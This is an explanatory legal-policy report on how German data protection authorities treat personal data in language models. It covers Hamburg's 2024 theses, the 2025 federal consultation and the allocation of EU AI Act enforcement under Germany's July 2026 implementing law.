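Suppose a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website. The agency bought the model from a developer that had trained it on personal data without a legal basis. A woman called Mia Müller types in her name, and the chatbot replies that she was convicted of fraud. This is false, and she demands a correction.

Under Hamburg's theses, the agency may keep using the model, because only the developer is responsible for the unlawful training. Ms Müller can ask the agency what data about her it processed in the input and output, and have that data corrected or erased, but she has no claim concerning the model.

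If the model contains personal data, the agency must first show that it looked into the model's training and took suitable precautions. Ms Müller's rights may also extend to the model. The Datenschutzkonferenz requires that a correction be possible in the application, for example by changing data or by further training. The agency could also filter out the false sentence. The conference regards such filters as helpful, but they do not generally count as erasure, because the data behind the sentence may still be available to the model and still relate to her.

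In practice the agency would probably install a filter in both cases, since it can hardly retrain another company's model. But only in the second case would Ms Müller have grounds to complain that the filter is not enough, and the authority might decide that the agency's safeguards are too weak for a chatbot open to the public.

The origin of the false sentence also matters. If the model invented the conviction, as it apparently guessed the day of Schrems's birthday, it contains no wrong entry to correct. To check whether it did, Rosenthal suggests repeating the question in different words and settings. An answer that keeps changing is probably a guess. Pesch considers such inventions a neglected part of the debate, because models can produce them even about people who do not appear in the training data. These people mainly need rights over the output, which Hamburg's theses also grant.

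Ms Müller's name is common, which may cause a further difficulty. LfDI Baden-Württemberg discusses a wrong answer to a question about someone's birthday and assumes that the name will often occur many times in the model without belonging to one identifiable person. The context of the question can make the person identifiable, for example if Ms Müller adds her home town.

### Has Hamburg changed its view?

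In its report for 2025, HmbBfDI wrote that the EDPB's opinion replaces the Hamburg theses and that it now applies the opinion in its own supervision. It described the theses as the start of the debate that led to the opinion, and did not say that they had been wrong. It still sees the main risks in the AI system, not in the mere existence of a model.

There were earlier signs of a change. In HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the office told Facebook and Instagram users in May that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models and that its influence cannot be removed. This does not strictly contradict the theses, since an influence need not be personal data, but it sounds very different. According to Pesch, two independent sources reported that Hamburg explicitly gave up its view at the Cologne hearing on Meta's training plans. The judges then came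 closer to that view. They held that an AI model is not a "data archive", according to the lawyer Flemming Moos (2025), who had himself argued in 2024 that language models contain no personal data.

The authority's review of LLMoin, a chatbot for Hamburg's public administration, ended in October 2025 and gives an idea of its current practice. HmbBfDI used the EDPB's opinion as its standard, including on the possibility that the developer had trained the model unlawfully. It found that filters and standing instructions to the model sufficiently limited the risk of extraction because only a restricted group of staff uses the system. A list of blocked content lets the administration act on objections and requests for correction or erasure. Staff may not enter especially sensitive data or data about minors. HmbBfDI criticised the instructions to the model and the information given to citizens,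 but had no fundamental objections, and in November it began to introduce LLMoin for its own work.

Under the 2024 theses, the Hamburg authority would not have needed to ask about the training. But it accepted a filter as sufficient to uphold people's rights, so the change has so far affected what an organisation must check more than what it must do for a complainant.

### The federal consultation of 2025

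On 10 July 2025 the Federal Commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, asked companies, researchers and others how to deal with personal data in AI models. She wanted to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations", according to BfDI (2025). The office started from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, word for word or in substance.

The consultation closed on 31 August, and the office evaluated 30 submissions. More than half came from business. Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results in January 2026:

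| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Can a language model be anonymous? | Depends on the risk in each case: 67%; always anonymous: 17%; never: 17% |
| How high is the risk that someone extracts personal data? | Real or high: 37%; low: 27%; reduced by safeguards: 16%; varies: 11%; extracted data are not personal: 9% |
| How can people exercise their rights? | In the system's input and output: 76%; impossible to tell whether someone is affected: 16%; by removing data from the model: 4%; by changing the law: 4% |

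The submissions were few and mostly came from interested parties, so these percentages show the range of opinion, not how common each view is in Germany. The two staff members noted that the view that models are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Even public bodies disagreed, with one treating language models as not anonymous as a matter of principle and another considering them always anonymous because they are mathematical abstractions.

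Industry groups mostly wanted data protection duties not to apply to the model itself. Bitkom (2025) stressed that models are not databases, and eco, the internet industry's association, compared processing in a trained model to the use of anonymised data. BVDW cited the Court of Justice's rulings on search engines and proposed letting people have particular outputs blocked. Pesch objects that models can undermine the right to erasure, because information that a person has had deleted from a website or removed from search results may still appear in a chatbot's answers. But she too accepts that a filter may be adequate in individual cases.

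Removing the data from the training set and retraining the model would be more thorough, but many respondents found this too expensive. One respondent used Mickey Mouse to show why removing data from a finished model is so difficult. Even if a developer takes out all the official pictures, the remaining copies and references will probably preserve the character. Pesch adds that removing some people's data may make other people's remaining data easier to extract. The digital policy association D64 argues in its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that strict anonymisation before training could leave language models unable to represent knowledge about the real world.

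### A narrower definition of personal data?

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice clarified that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case did not concern AI. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had given a consultancy comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The comments remained personal data for the board because it could match the codes to the names. Such data need not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying who wrote the comments.

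This supports Rosenthal's approach of asking what each user of a model can find out. It supports Hamburg's original position less, because that position did not depend on the user. A chatbot also differs from coded comments in that the user needs no separate list of names, since the name in the question may be enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if another organisation could. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. A company that uses a model internally could then more easily argue that the model contains no personal data for its purposes, but the operator of a public chatbot would still have to expect users to ask about people by name.

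## What role did the authorities seek under the EU AI Act, and what did they get?

The GDPR protects the people whose data an AI system processes. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates the system itself, much as product safety law regulates machines or toys. It bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems and requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI. Both laws can apply to the same chatbot or recruitment tool, and the German data protection authorities wanted to enforce both. In July 2026 Germany instead gave the main role in enforcing the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), its regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks.

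### What the AI Act left to the member states

By 2 August 2025, every member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and can order corrections or impose fines. Each state also had to name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test certain high-risk systems.

The Act largely leaves open which authorities supervise AI. Authorities that already inspect medical devices or toys normally check the AI in them too, and financial supervisors do the same for AI in regulated financial business. Many other high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment, schools and policing, had no comparable system of supervision.

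Article 74(8) limits a member state's choice of authority for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and elections. The state must name either its data protection authorities or another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those conditions include complete independence.

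The German contest concerned only AI systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, through its AI Office.

Germany missed the deadline for naming its AI supervisory authorities. In HmbBfDI's *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025), Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, urged the federal government to act. He said the new authorities would need enough staff who understood AI, data law and product safety law.

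### What the data protection authorities asked for

In the DSK's position paper of 3 May 2024, *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, the data protection authorities offered to become the general market surveillance authorities for the whole Act.

The authorities argued that they would supervise most AI systems anyway, since most process personal data and the AI Act does not replace the GDPR. If they enforced both laws, a company, public office or citizen would usually deal with only one authority. They already had the necessary independence, experience with complaints and advice, and procedures for agreeing on common positions in Germany and Europe.

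Under their plan, the Federal Commissioner would supervise systems offered nationwide and represent Germany on the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act. The state authorities would mainly supervise systems that companies and public offices develop or use internally. Financial and other sector regulators would keep their tasks.

A single authority for both laws would have simplified matters for many companies, but the authorities' promise of uniform application was less convincing. Ten weeks after the position paper, Hamburg published its theses on language models, which other German authorities did not share. *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2026), written on behalf of the AI industry, similarly cites the Data Protection Conference as evidence that voluntary coordination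 often fails to prevent differences in enforcement.

The federal digital ministry's draft law of September 2025 made the agency responsible even for the sensitive areas under Article 74(8). In a press release of 4 September, *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025), Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, called this a massive weakening of fundamental rights.

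The conference's formal reply, the DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), followed on 10 October. It no longer asked for the whole Act and made three narrower demands:

- The data protection authorities should supervise the systems covered by Article 74(8). They already supervise the same systems under data protection law, so a second authority would duplicate the work.
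- They should have the final say on data protection questions, with binding effect on the agency.
- They should be able to run regulatory sandboxes with a focus on data protection. In a sandbox, developers try out an AI system under an authority's guidance, and those who follow the guidance in good faith are safe from fines.

By March 2026 the government's bill was before the Bundestag, and the Federal Commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, focused on cooperation between authorities. Her written statement, the BfDI's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), did not repeat the demand for the tasks under Article 74(8). She proposed that data protection authorities write binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities to apply in simple cases. In complex cases, market surveillance authorities would have to obtain the data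 protection authority's assessment and take it into account.

She based this on a July 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Under that ruling, an authority that examines data protection law in its own proceedings must consult the competent data protection authority and may have to wait for its decision. Specht-Riemenschneider also wanted the law to confirm that data protection authorities interpret Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which allows providers of certain systems to process especially sensitive data.

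### The case for the Federal Network Agency

The federal government explained its choice in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It feared that several authorities would interpret the Act differently and that companies would not know whom to contact. AI specialists are scarce, and separate authorities would compete for them. The government also argued that data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation, while the Act is meant above all to create uniform market rules and legal certainty to promote innovation.

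Specht-Riemenschneider objected that this generalised too much, and argued that the Act takes the independence of data protection supervision as its standard for the most sensitive uses. The government's point is stronger for technical standards and product testing than for police systems, which the data protection authorities already supervise.

Business groups mostly sided with the government. Kilian sits on the board of the KI Bundesverband, an association of more than 650 AI companies and experts. He argued that companies almost always use AI systems across state borders, so differing demands from state authorities would distort competition. He also expected a federal agency to attract specialists more easily, and expected savings because the agency has tasks under other digital laws. The TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, welcomed the pooling of supervision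 at the agency in its press release *KI-MIG*. In a resolution of their conference, the DMK, the states' own digital ministers had also backed a central role for the agency in supervising business.

The pooled staff will be small at first. The bill provided for 43 posts at the agency, and Kilian doubted this was enough. Spain's AI authority had around 55 employees, although its tasks were somewhat narrower and the country's AI industry is much smaller.

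### The states' constitutional objection

The ministry's draft would have let the agency supervise AI in state police forces and schools. The DSK considered this a clear breach of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which generally leaves administration to the states. The federal government relied on its power to legislate on economic matters. The DSK believed this power covers a state body that develops AI for a market, but not a police force that uses a system for its own work. The state of Hamburg agreed that uniform application was preferable, but insisted that this could not override the constitution.

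The government gave way. Its bill left the supervision of state bodies to authorities that the states would name themselves.

The states had won the task but then worried about carrying it out separately. In its opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, asked for an option to hand the task to the agency by treaty, because sixteen parallel structures would tie up specialists and could lead to different decisions. Bundesregierung (2026) contains both the opinion and the reply, in which the government promised to examine the idea. The final law does not include it. According to the bill, the law costs the states and municipalities about €33 million a year, roughly twice what it costs the federal level.

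### Does the solution comply with Article 74(8)?

The data protection authorities and the government disagreed on whether Germany could name anyone else for the sensitive areas. The state authorities claimed in a press release that the AI Act had already assigned the task to them. The DSK was more cautious in its opinion of October 2025. It interpreted the words "any other authority" as a provision for countries where another independent body already supervises data protection in policing. In support, it cited recital 159 of the Act, which mentions powers that the Law Enforcement Directive has conferred on the market surveillance authorities. In Germany, only the data protection authorities have such powers.

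The wording of the article favours the government's reading, because it allows a choice between the data protection authorities and another authority named under the same conditions. If only bodies with existing powers under the directive qualified, the reference to conditions would be hard to explain. The recital shows what lawmakers may have had in mind, but it is a weak basis for removing an option that the article expressly includes.

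The stronger objection concerns independence. The government created a chamber inside the agency, modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers. By law, the chamber is completely independent and takes no instructions. Staff answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The government argued that an authority in this sense can be part of a larger body, provided nobody outside can direct it.

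The chamber's three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents. The Left party doubted that this overlap met the Act's requirements, and the Greens wanted a separately organised independent office. The Bundesrat saw a risk that the European Commission would bring infringement proceedings, and asked whether data protection authorities could take part in the chamber. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions.

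The criticism is reasonable because the same people also lead an agency that the digital ministry partly supervises. The ministry could not lawfully instruct them on a police system, but they would still depend on it in their other work. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether this is compatible with complete independence.

### What the law of July 2026 provides

The Bundestag's digital committee approved the bill on 10 June 2026 with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD, according to its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The Greens had taken up Specht-Riemenschneider's proposals on binding guidelines and Article 10(5), but the committee rejected their motion.

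The law bears the date of 22 July, and the text is in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the official gazette. Its main part, known as the KI-MIG, divides the tasks as follows:

- **Section 2(1)** makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another.
- **Sections 2(5) and 4** assign the sensitive areas under Article 74(8) to the three-member chamber, except where state bodies are involved. It decides by simple majority and reports to the Bundestag every year.
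- **Section 2(6)** leaves AI systems that state bodies provide or use to authorities named under state law.
- **Section 8** makes the agency the central complaints office. It forwards complaints to other authorities if they are responsible.
- **Section 9(4)** obliges market surveillance authorities to involve the data protection authorities where a case touches their area.
- **Section 13(2)** obliges the agency to involve the competent data protection authority in its regulatory sandbox.

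Section 9(4) gives the data protection authorities much less than they wanted. It does not specify when or how the agency must involve them, and it does not make their opinion binding. The same applies to the competition authority and the future authority for the cybersecurity of digital products. Section 9(2) also requires the agency and these authorities to notify each other of planned measures that affect the other's area. The Court of Justice's ruling in the Meta case limits how far the agency can depart from a data protection authority's view. The data protection authorities also keep all their GDPR powers.

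The authorities have a stronger role in the sandbox. Article 59 of the AI Act sets conditions for reusing personal data there, and under section 13(2) the data protection authority itself assesses whether a project meets them. According to Specht-Riemenschneider's statement, the government's reasoning also leaves it to these authorities to finalize the data protection guidance for participants.

The law does not expressly allow data protection authorities to run AI Act sandboxes of their own. That option is open to authorities with tasks under the Act, which would include a state commissioner if the state had named the office under section 2(6). Data protection authorities can still advise developers in other ways, as the Federal Commissioner does through the ReguLab programme.

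### Three systems and their supervisors

The division of tasks depends on who uses a system and for what:

| System | AI Act | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| A company's recruitment tool | Federal Network Agency | Normally the data protection authority of the company's state |
| A high-risk system of the federal police | The independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency | Federal Commissioner |
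| A high-risk system of a state police force | The authority named by the state | The state's data protection authority |

The first row applies even to banks. The financial regulator BaFin supervises their AI for credit checks, but in its reply to the Bundesrat the government assigns their recruitment tools to the agency, because these tools have no direct connection with financial services.

Suppose a company in Hesse rejects an applicant, and she suspects that its hiring software disadvantages women. She can complain to the agency, which examines whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If her complaint also concerns data protection, the agency forwards it to the Hessian commissioner, who examines the legal basis for processing her data and whether a person with real discretion made the decision. The two authorities can exchange information, including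 personal data and business secrets, where this is strictly necessary for their tasks under the AI Act. If they disagree on a data protection question, section 9(4) has no procedure for settling it.

Each state decides who supervises its police under the AI Act. If the state names its data protection commissioner, one office applies both the AI Act and data protection law, as the authorities had proposed for the whole country. If it names another body, that body must meet the independence conditions of Article 74(8) for the sensitive uses. In either case, no authority may fine the police under the AI Act, because section 17 exempts public bodies from fines.

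### The states' choices and the first months

Section 2(6) sets no deadline for the states and does not require them to choose their data protection authorities. The choice can matter to suppliers, who may face different demands in different states for the same school or town hall software. The agency has a coordination centre to promote a common interpretation, but the centre can only advise state authorities. The Bundestag's committee added the option of a joint federal and state committee on AI. The agency must publish the names and tasks of all market surveillance authorities on its website.

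North Rhine-Westphalia is planning the first state-run AI sandbox. Botta (2026), who testified as an expert at the Bundestag hearing, supports the idea in *Gerangel im Sandkasten* but criticises the draft law. The draft separates supervision in the sandbox from later market surveillance, so a company might have to convince a second authority after leaving the sandbox. It also splits data protection supervision, and he sees no benefit in this. He expects disputes over responsibility and more legal uncertainty than innovation if the draft becomes law unchanged.

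The law is too recent for there to be a record of how the authorities work together under it. The chamber's first annual report is due by 31 March 2027. The committee added a requirement that the government evaluate the authorities' cooperation within 18 months of the law taking effect, so by early 2028. The evaluation must include the data protection authorities.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Kilian noted in March that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, might change this timetable. By June the Council of the EU had approved the amendments to the AI Act in principle, and lawmakers aimed to complete them before 2 August. Providers and users should therefore check their deadlines in the current version of the Act rather than the 2024 text.

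### The plan to centralise data protection supervision

The federal government also wants to change who enforces the GDPR. On 2 December 2026 the cabinet adopted a two-page outline that would move supervision of businesses "as completely as possible" from the states to the Federal Commissioner, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*. In the private sector, the Federal Commissioner currently supervises only telecoms and postal companies. The states would continue to supervise their own public bodies and non-commercial organisations such as clubs.

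The outline is the basis for a reform of the Federal Data Protection Act and is not yet law. The government believes it can pass the reform without the Bundesrat's consent because it has the power to legislate on economic and labour law.

The state authorities oppose the plan. They prefer a Bundesrat resolution and a set of reform proposals called the "Stuttgarter Impulse", according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung*.

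If the reform passes, the company in Hesse would still have two supervisors: the Federal Commissioner for the personal data in its recruitment tool, and the Federal Network Agency for the tool's compliance with the AI Act. But it would no longer face differences between state data protection authorities.
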